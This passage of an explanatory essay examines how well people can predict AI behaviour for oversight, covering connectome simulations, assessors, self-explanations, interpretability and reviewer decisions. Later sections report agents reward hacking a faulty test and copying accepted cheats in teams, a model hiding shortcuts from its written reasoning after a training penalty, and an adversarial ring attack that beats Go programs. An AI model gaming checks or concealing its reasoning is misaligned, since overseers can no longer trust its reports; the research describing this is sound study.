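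Byrnes argues that engineers could reproduce the brain's learning algorithm without understanding its innate drives, and then give the system whatever rewards they liked. Such a system could learn and plan much as people do without caring about anyone or wanting their approval. He expects its motives to be alien and dangerous unless researchers work out how to build suitable drives. If he is right, copying the algorithm could make a system more capable without making its goals easier to predict. Observers who knew the system was brain-like might also wrongly assume it had human motives.

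### From a wiring diagram to behavior

The most literal way to copy biology is to simulate an entire nervous system from its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Researchers published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later it still doesn't fully explain how signals travel through the worm. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, one reason is that some signals pass between neurons outside the mapped connections.

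The fruit fly now provides a more detailed test. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord. They took the neurons' properties from an earlier model and didn't train the network. Fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body, so that smells activated the sensory neurons and the leg neurons moved the legs.

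The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of 32 odor sources. When the researchers rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. Wiring therefore accounts for much of this behavior, as long as the fly can sense its surroundings.

The same simulation also made errors that nothing in the map indicated. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven worked as they do in a real fly. One pathway for escape jumps failed because it depends on an electrical connection that the map leaves out. Smells activated 68% of the cells in a memory center, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one group of connections. Activating a certain steering neuron makes a real fly turn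 toward the neuron's side, but the simulated fly turned the other way.

Some behavior doesn't depend on the exact wiring. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two flies and compared each with 30 rewired versions. For one fly, 9 of the rewired networks produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real network's, and for the other, 14 did. But the real wiring made opposing muscles alternate better than any rewired version did. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08.

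Guan and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers used the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to make a simulated fly walk realistically. The researchers had trained the links between the worm's network and the fly's body. A system can therefore contain real biological wiring and still get its behavior mostly from training.

Details missing from a connectome can reverse a conclusion about it. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) notes that the map doesn't show how easily each cell fires or how quickly its connections change, so modelers have to choose these values. In a model of how flies remember smells, one part of the real wiring gave 0.09 higher accuracy than a shuffled version when Liu chose the best values for each. When Liu allowed only values that agreed with measurements from living flies, the real wiring gave 0.09 lower accuracy. At the most realistic value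 for one type of cell, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, which means the model was missing something. In a third method, Liu chose values that suited the real wiring and used them for the shuffled versions too. Some findings held up under all three methods. For example, keeping the signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, although it made no clear difference at about half of the individual settings.

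A human connectome is much further away. Mineault and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mapping one with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, though they thought newer methods might bring the cost below $1 billion within ten years.

Even a perfect simulation of a person would be only as predictable as a person. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The students who watched lunar landings misjudged about a third of the human player's attempts, which would be a poor level of predictability for a system that has to be reliable.

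### Likeness of mechanism and likeness of behavior

The evidence links predictability more closely to how a system behaves than to how it works inside. In the lunar lander experiment, the AI's unfamiliar flying style probably made it harder to predict. A system that worked very differently from a brain but flew in a familiar style would have looked to the students like a human player.

Humanlike behavior also doesn't seem to require much brain-like mechanism. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's judgments of similarity, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Harmonization helped most with a vision transformer, which lacks the local connections, modeled on the visual cortex, that convolutional networks have. Gokce and Schrimpf found that with more training,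 models' behavior kept getting closer to people's even after their ability to predict brain activity had leveled off. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a language model that learned from the results of 160 psychology tasks and could then predict human behavior across a broad range of them.

The best remaining argument for copying the brain's mechanisms is that two systems that share whatever produces their behavior should also behave alike in situations nobody has tested. A network can match people on the images researchers use to train and test it but differ from them on others, as the robust classifiers did once a program searched for pictures on which they would disagree. The expectation is reasonable, but the altered networks described here can't confirm it because they share only fragments of the brain's mechanism.

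Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test. They could show people examples of answers from a harmonized network and an equally accurate ordinary one, then ask them to predict which new images each network would get wrong. Using both ordinary and unusual images would show whether any advantage extends beyond familiar cases. Asking the same people to predict another person's errors would show how much improvement is possible.

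## Can AI behavior be predicted without any resemblance to people?

People can predict an AI system's behavior from evidence about the system instead of using their own minds as a model. Some methods require only the system's size or past results, while others use its explanations or internal activity.

### Averages from scaling laws

Scaling laws need the least information. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that average loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, provided they have enough data:

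loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Multiplying N, the number of weights, by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Developers can extrapolate such curves a long way. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth of the computation.

These forecasts don't require the model to resemble a person. They work partly because the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so surprises on single tokens mostly cancel out.

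Test scores are less regular. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that accuracy depends on how hard a benchmark's questions are. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 79.8% of the problems from a mathematics competition. That figure is a poor guide to the model's scores on other mathematics tests, and it doesn't indicate which problems the model will solve.

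A common measure of single-case forecasts is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. Someone who gives every question a 79.8% chance of success also scores 0.5, even if the model gets exactly 79.8% of the questions right.

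### Learning from past results

An assessor tries to do better by learning which questions a model tends to fail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for assessors. It includes the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Assessors learn from some of the questions and are tested on others.

An assessor may examine the question, and even the model's internal activity as it reads the question, but not the model's answer. This avoids running the model on questions it will predictably fail, and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. In the first assessors, a program turned the text of each question into a list of numbers, and a standard classifier learned to predict from those numbers whether the model would succeed. With four ways of producing the numbers and three classifiers,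 there were 492 model-assessor pairs.

Scoring the assessors alone would reward bad models, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore score each model together with its assessor. They choose the highest error rate a user would tolerate, then reject the questions with the lowest forecast chance of a correct answer until the model's error rate on the rest is within that limit. The score is the share of questions that remain.

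For example, suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and a user tolerates 10% errors. A perfect assessor could accept 833 questions, the 750 the model gets right plus 83 it gets wrong. If the assessor's forecasts are no better than guessing, about a quarter of any large group it accepts will be wrong, so the user can't rely on the model for any of the questions.

The trade-off can favor a less accurate model. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a system that is right 66% of the time has an assessor with a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better). Another system is right only 50% of the time, but its assessor scores 0.029. The second system and its assessor can safely handle more questions together when the user tolerates 1%, 5% or 10% errors. In another illustration, with 20% errors allowed, one such pair has to reject 80% of the questions and the other 60%, so the second can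 handle twice as many.

Most assessors did about as well as guessing or as always stating the model's average accuracy, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right, so the best pairs could still accept many questions with an error limit of 20%. The share of questions accepted dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%.

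The assessors did even worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks. Their probabilities became particularly unreliable, and the pairs that had done best on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best.

Some of the apparent failures may be faults in the test. The researchers list five questions that GPT-4o got wrong even though its assessor had been most confident it would succeed. One asks for another way to write 3 × (4 × 7), and three of the options, 21 × 4, 7 × 12 and 4 × 21, are all correct. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and includes the right answer in two spellings. No assessor could reliably predict which correct options would be marked wrong.

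### Matching abilities to demands

An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may have little basis for prediction when the wording changes. Capability profiles are meant to carry over better because they describe what a task requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. If you know an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict they will fail at three. Knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts is much less useful unless you know how high the bar was.

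Zhou and colleagues developed 18 scales for how much a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's thoughts, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorized common ones, and how much work it involves, because ten easy additions give a model ten chances to make a mistake.

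A language model used written instructions to rate each question's demands on every scale from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a story about someone who looks for a marble where she left it, not knowing that another person has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Unlike an average score, the ability profile also shows why the model is likely to fail.

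To turn the demands into probabilities, the researchers trained an assessor for each of 15 language models. It used the 18 ratings and one more for how easy it would be to guess the answer. They compared it with two assessors that learned from the text of the questions. The 16,108 questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC, with more accurate models counting for more:

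| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a language model trained for this purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, reduced to an average of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Forecasts based on the demand ratings were no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they were more accurate on new ones. Their probabilities were also more reliable, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

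The drop was larger for models that reason at length. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is that too few of the questions were hard enough to make the strongest models fail. If so, measuring the limits of the much stronger models of 2026 this way would require harder questions.

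The scores are much better than those in *PredictaBoard*, but the two tests aren't equally hard. In *PredictaBoard*, assessors had to tell apart questions from a single difficult exam. The 63 tasks probably varied more in difficulty, which makes successes and failures easier to separate, and even the crudest assessor scored 0.81 on familiar tasks.

The scales use human concepts drawn partly from research on human abilities, and people can read and apply them. But the method doesn't assume that a model's abilities are correlated the way human abilities are. Someone who predicts a model's performance from what people find hard treats difficulty as a single quantity, whereas a profile can record that the model has vast knowledge but plans poorly.

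Prunty and colleagues applied the idea to jobs. They used results on about 19,500 benchmark questions to estimate the abilities of six AI systems made by Google and OpenAI. They also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work to choose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five abilities it depended on most. The employees only had to describe their own work, not predict what an AI system could do, which people do badly.

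A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its abilities:

log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here each c is the logarithm of an ability, and each w is the share of points that employees gave to that ability. All six systems had similar profiles. Their average c was 5.59 for memory of facts, 4.02 for language, 1.99 for planning actions and 0.29 for tracking objects that are out of sight. The largest difference between systems was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

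An average can hide a serious weakness. An activity that depends equally on memory of facts and on tracking hidden objects would score (5.59 + 0.29) / 2 = 2.94. That is close to the 3.01 for an activity that depends equally on language and planning, even though a system that loses track of objects might be useless for the first activity. The researchers can change the formula to give the weakest ability more weight, but someone has to decide when to do that.

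A higher score suggests that a system is a better candidate for a trial, but the scores are only comparative and don't give a probability of success. To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known abilities, and the method correctly identified which of two systems was more suitable about 90% of the time. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the method, so it doesn't show that the scores predict how well real systems would do on each activity.

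### Signs of trouble in the question

The way a model processes a question can also help predict whether its answer will be wrong. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probabilities that models give to the words they read to predict when the models would misunderstand figurative language. The models had to decide, for example, whether an idiom was meant literally.

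The method uses surprisal, which researchers also use to explain human reading times, and related measures such as how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. A small classifier learns which patterns in these measures come before errors. Some patterns span the whole sentence, and others only the risky phrase. In an idiom such as "kick the bucket", the words should become easier to predict as the phrase goes on. If they don't, the model may not have recognized the idiom. For one sentence, the classifier predicted an 81% chance of failure, and the model did fail.

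Mi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of sentences containing idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. On the hardest sets, simpler signals such as the average probability of the words often detected none of the larger models' errors. The new measures detected errors in many of these cases, though the improvement was clearest for very small models.

Because the measures reflect the model's own difficulty, they can give a warning even when a person would find the sentence easy. For larger models, however, the most useful measures were those for the risky phrase, which was already marked in the test sentences but wouldn't be in an ordinary request. All five sets also concern figurative language, so the results don't show whether the same measures would catch a misread contract or an arithmetic mistake.

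### Explanations as an aid to prediction

When a model has already answered one question, its explanation of that answer might help people predict the next. Counterfactual simulatability measures this. A person or an AI judge sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question. They do this with and without the model's explanation, and the value of the explanation is the difference:

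gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The explanation doesn't have to be a true account of how the model works, as long as it improves the predictions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered the questions in several ways, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds" or "a car" to "a sports car". GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

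The gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. They sometimes misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Explanations helped AI judges much more than they helped the volunteers, who also improved at least slightly. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of the gain may have come from attempting more questions, since the judges could decline to make a prediction.

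In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same researchers compared several kinds of explanation. An AI judge predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage after seeing their answer to a first. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
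|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The same kind of influence information, rewritten to read more smoothly | About 2 |
| The single word or phrase that most influenced the answer | −1 to 1 |

Smooth writing didn't make an explanation more useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, even when the judge was predicting a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama 3's own answers and by about 18 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Much of the gain therefore came from helping the judge understand the passage. For example, the judge could learn from the reasoning that the text mentioned an office of Western medicine but not the Eastern one in the question.

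Both studies altered or replaced questions in planned ways. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined unexpected behavior in conversations with real users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain a line of code, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, it produces whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "max" and "min" had apparently led Gemma to treat the inputs as limits.

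Thousands of such investigations produced measurements of how changes to the prompt affected behavior, along with written explanations of that behavior. The researchers used the explanations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behavior. Five other AI systems then predicted whether particular changes would affect that behavior, with and without the explanations.

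Explanations from the untrained models didn't affect the predictors' accuracy. Those from the trained models made the weaker predictors more accurate but the stronger ones less accurate. Training had taught the models to give specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. Such explanations can still help a weak predictor, which has little else to rely on, but a strong predictor can often work out the answer from the conversation itself, so a wrong explanation is more likely to replace a correct prediction.

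Hong and Roth had also found smaller gains for the stronger AI judge, but no general loss. The difference may come from the tasks. A model's explanation of why Aristotle didn't use a laptop can include a fact that also answers the next question, but its explanation of an odd mistake often leaves out the cause.

### Humanlike accounts of a different process

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can sound human and still be wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

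Claude had probably learned to describe addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of adding. Someone who believed its description would expect mistakes mainly in sums that require carrying. Claude's actual method used an estimate, and a poor one could make the answer wrong by ten even when there was nothing to carry.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its choices. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always chose it, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Someone reading the reasoning would have expected the show's fame to matter more than its place on the list.

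Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who predicted the model's behavior from its reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

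### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, its internal activity might be a better guide. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools. One answers questions about a model's internal activity, another describes it in writing, and the third breaks it into labeled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted, with one of the tools or with none, whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behavior.

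None of the tools improved predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and when the model under study reasoned before answering. The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. For changes that did affect behavior, the written descriptions stated a cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

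Similar tools have helped researchers find behavior that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those tests, the internal activity often contained a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word. The causes of ordinary mistakes are usually in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so finding them inside the model doesn't add much. The predictors in the experiment also could only read the internal activity, not change it and see what happened. Tools that trace how one part of a network affects another might do better.

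Training a model to make predictions worked better than asking it for explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions about whether a particular change to a prompt would alter their own behavior, paired with the measured answers. Afterward, both predicted the effects of new changes about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. They also did well on conversations from a source not used in training, and on tests where a user's hint might have influenced the answer.

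The researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behavior, and did the same with data about Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behavior as well as the model itself did. An earlier study had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but on a narrower task.

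In this experiment, a different model with the same records could predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself could, even though a model shares its entire mechanism with itself, which is the closest resemblance possible. The models had to answer yes or no without trying out the altered prompt, so they couldn't simulate themselves in the way that people may simulate one another.

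## What has to be predictable for human oversight to work?

How good a forecast has to be depends on its use. Someone overseeing an AI system has to decide where to use it, which of its answers to check, when to step in and when to stop using it. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe control of AI as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behavior, and they treat predictability as a condition for control.

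### Four decisions

Each decision needs a different forecast:

| Decision | What the overseer has to predict | How early | How accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to deploy | How often the system will fail at this kind of work, and how bad the worst failures could be | Before anyone relies on it | A close estimate of the average, and an upper limit on severe failures |
| Which cases to check | Which cases are most likely to be wrong | Before anyone acts on the answer | Well enough to put the cases in roughly the right order |
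| When to intervene | Whether the next action could cause serious or permanent harm | Before the action takes effect, sometimes within seconds | Very few missed dangers, and few enough false alarms that people still respond |
| When to withdraw | Whether failures are becoming more common or have a common cause | Before much harm builds up | Well enough to tell a real change from chance |

None of these decisions requires predicting the system's exact output. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company needs to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offending people and help sell the product. It would gain little from knowing the words in advance, because it wants something original.

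Deciding when to intervene is hard because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. A monitoring program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the safe actions will produce about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false. A person who must read them all may soon stop reading carefully.

Deciding when to withdraw a system depends mostly on checking enough cases. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a reviewer who checks 20 cases will typically find two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. A reviewer who checks 200 will find about 20 instead of 10, which rarely happens by chance.

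### An illustrative review

This example uses invented numbers to show how much it matters which cases a system gets wrong. A system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer has time to check 200 cases and catches every error in the cases they check. The reviewer can choose the 200 cases that look hardest to people, or let a statistical predictor choose.

| Where the errors are, and who chooses | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate in the 800 unchecked cases |
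|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors are in the cases that look hardest, and the reviewer chooses those | 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Errors are spread evenly, and the reviewer chooses the cases that look hardest | 10 | 40 | 5% |
| Errors are spread evenly across human difficulty, and a predictor chooses 200 cases that contain 60% of them | 30 | 20 | 2.5% |

The system is 95% accurate in every row. When its errors are unrelated to how hard people find a case, checking the hardest-looking cases is no better than checking at random, and the reviewer would have to check 800 cases to catch 40 errors. A predictor that learns from past results, such as an assessor, can recover much of the lost efficiency even if the system is nothing like a person.

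The reviewer could also draw the wrong conclusion from what they find. Someone who finds 10 errors in the hardest-looking cases, and believes that 80% of all errors are there, will estimate that the system made 12 or 13 errors when it actually made 50. A bad method of choosing cases makes the system look better than it is. People may not realize that their method is bad, just as the students in the lunar lander experiment didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI than at predicting the human.

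A small random sample of the unchecked cases can reveal whether errors are spread evenly. In a sample of 50, the reviewer should expect two or three errors if they are, but fewer than one if 80% of the errors were in the cases already checked.

The table gives all errors equal weight. Suppose instead that 49 of the errors cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. A reviewer who catches 40 of the cheap errors but misses the expensive one prevents less than 4% of the damage. They would do better to review the cases where the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is highest, which requires predicting how severe errors will be as well as where they will occur.

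Errors are also easier to find when they have a common cause. If all 50 come from one type of form that the system misreads, a reviewer who understands the first error can search for forms of that type and find the rest.

### Finding the areas where a system is reliable

Most people start using an AI system without a predictor of where it fails. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out mathematically how much worse off this leaves them. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can do. Between pylons, the system interpolates from the nearest of those tasks, and it is less accurate where the pylons are far apart.

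Suppose that the spans between pylons alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters. But a person who walks across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Someone who considers spans of up to 6 meters safe would accept the bridge if they knew only that its spans average 5 meters, but would spend most of the walk on spans they consider unsafe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Similarly, users spend more time in a system's gaps than the number of gaps suggests.

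In the full model, the pylons are at random places along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The correct answer varies randomly from one task to the next. For a task at distance a from the pylon on one side and b from the pylon on the other, the expected squared error is

error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two pylons. Its average over all tasks is 1/(3λ), twice the value calculated from the average gap.

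Gans then assumes that an answer is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where q is the largest error at which the answer is still worth having. A user who can't tell where the system is accurate should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ), and gains nothing on average if q is exactly 1/(3λ). By Gans's formulas, a user who could see the error in advance would, at that same threshold, use the system for about 60% of tasks and gain about a third of what a perfect system would provide. Knowing where the system works can therefore make it valuable even if the system itself doesn't improve.

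In this model, scaling up the system makes the errors smaller but leaves them just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters, but a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. An extra pylon helps most in the middle of the longest span, because the benefit grows with the square of the span's length. Splitting an 8-meter span helps 16 times as much as splitting a 2-meter one, but a developer would get equal credit for either on a benchmark with one question per span.

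Users can also learn where the system is reliable by testing it. Gans derives a limit on how much uncertainty remains after t tests, for a user who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about. If reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, and tasks differ in d independent ways, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

t^(−1/(1 + d))

Halving the limit takes four times as many tests if tasks differ in only one way, and 64 times as many if they differ in five. This may be why people can learn to use a system well for a narrow, repetitive job but have trouble with open-ended work. The result guarantees that a careful tester will learn at least this fast. It doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster, although Gans calls it a speed limit.

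Cautious users may also avoid tasks on which the system once failed, in which case they get no new evidence about those tasks and won't notice when an update fixes the problem. Gans assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything, but real updates sometimes do, so an overseer also has to retest areas where the system used to be reliable.

The model is a mathematical argument and doesn't measure any real system. It also assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. People may ask mostly about common subjects, where systems have the most training data, and so encounter fewer gaps than the model predicts.

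### Weaknesses that an opponent can find

An average can also hide failures that almost never happen until someone causes them deliberately. For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attacking program won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

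The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Nothing in the programs' record against strong players suggested that such a simple plan would work.

KataGo's own estimates of its chance of winning don't provide a warning either. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program still predicts a win for many moves after its position has become hopeless. An overseer who waited for the estimate to fall would learn of the failure too late.

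Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

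| Defense | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

In these games, each defended program could search extensively before every move. The defenses worked well against attacks used in training and made new attacks harder to find. But the new attackers mostly used variations on the same ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them about equally well, whereas each one could defeat a program trained on the others.

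KataGo's developer had suggested that the brain-inspired layout of convolutional networks might cause the weakness. The third defense used a transformer instead, and it had the weakness too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, and later versions may be stronger.

Ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games, so a player who uses KataGo to study can mostly ignore the problem. An overseer can't ignore rare failures if opponents choose the cases, as they do in fraud detection or computer security. Someone who finds one reliable way to cause a failure can use it every time, and the system's average accuracy will no longer describe its results.

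### Errors that systems share

Companies often run many copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one case a day, with a 5% chance of failure, so that there are 50 failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, there will almost always be between 30 and 70 a day, and a team that can deal with 100 a day will be enough. If every copy fails under the same conditions, there will be no failures on most days and 1,000 on about one day in twenty.

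Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. If each model is wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 cases had errors. Assuming the checking model is also wrong 5% of the time and overlooks an error whenever it would have made one on the same case, it would miss two or three of the 50 if the two models' errors were independent (r = 0), and about 26 if their correlation were 0.5.

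Systems developed separately can share a weakness. The ring attack also works on Go programs from several other teams. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program.

A person may therefore check a model's answers better than a second model would, because people and models fail on different things. On the ARC puzzles, for example, the models' results were more similar to one another's than to people's. This difference makes a model's errors hard to foresee, but it can also make them easier to catch once a person examines the answer, though the person still has to know which answers to examine.

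### Groups of agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, and they can behave very differently in a team than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents made their code return the wrong answer.

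When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents cheated.

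When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer judging individual submissions rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, and 82% cheated if the record showed that it had.

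Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on the task as well as the group.

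Vaid expected some of this from research on people, who break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The agents were likewise far more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted. The analogy with human behavior predicted the direction of this effect, but it predicted the agents' response to rejection less well, since most of them still copied a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as permission.

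The models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other researchers, using a different setup, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so a model that behaves well in one team may not do so in another. Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But an overseer who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly mispredicted how a team of its copies would behave.

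### What the rules and standards require

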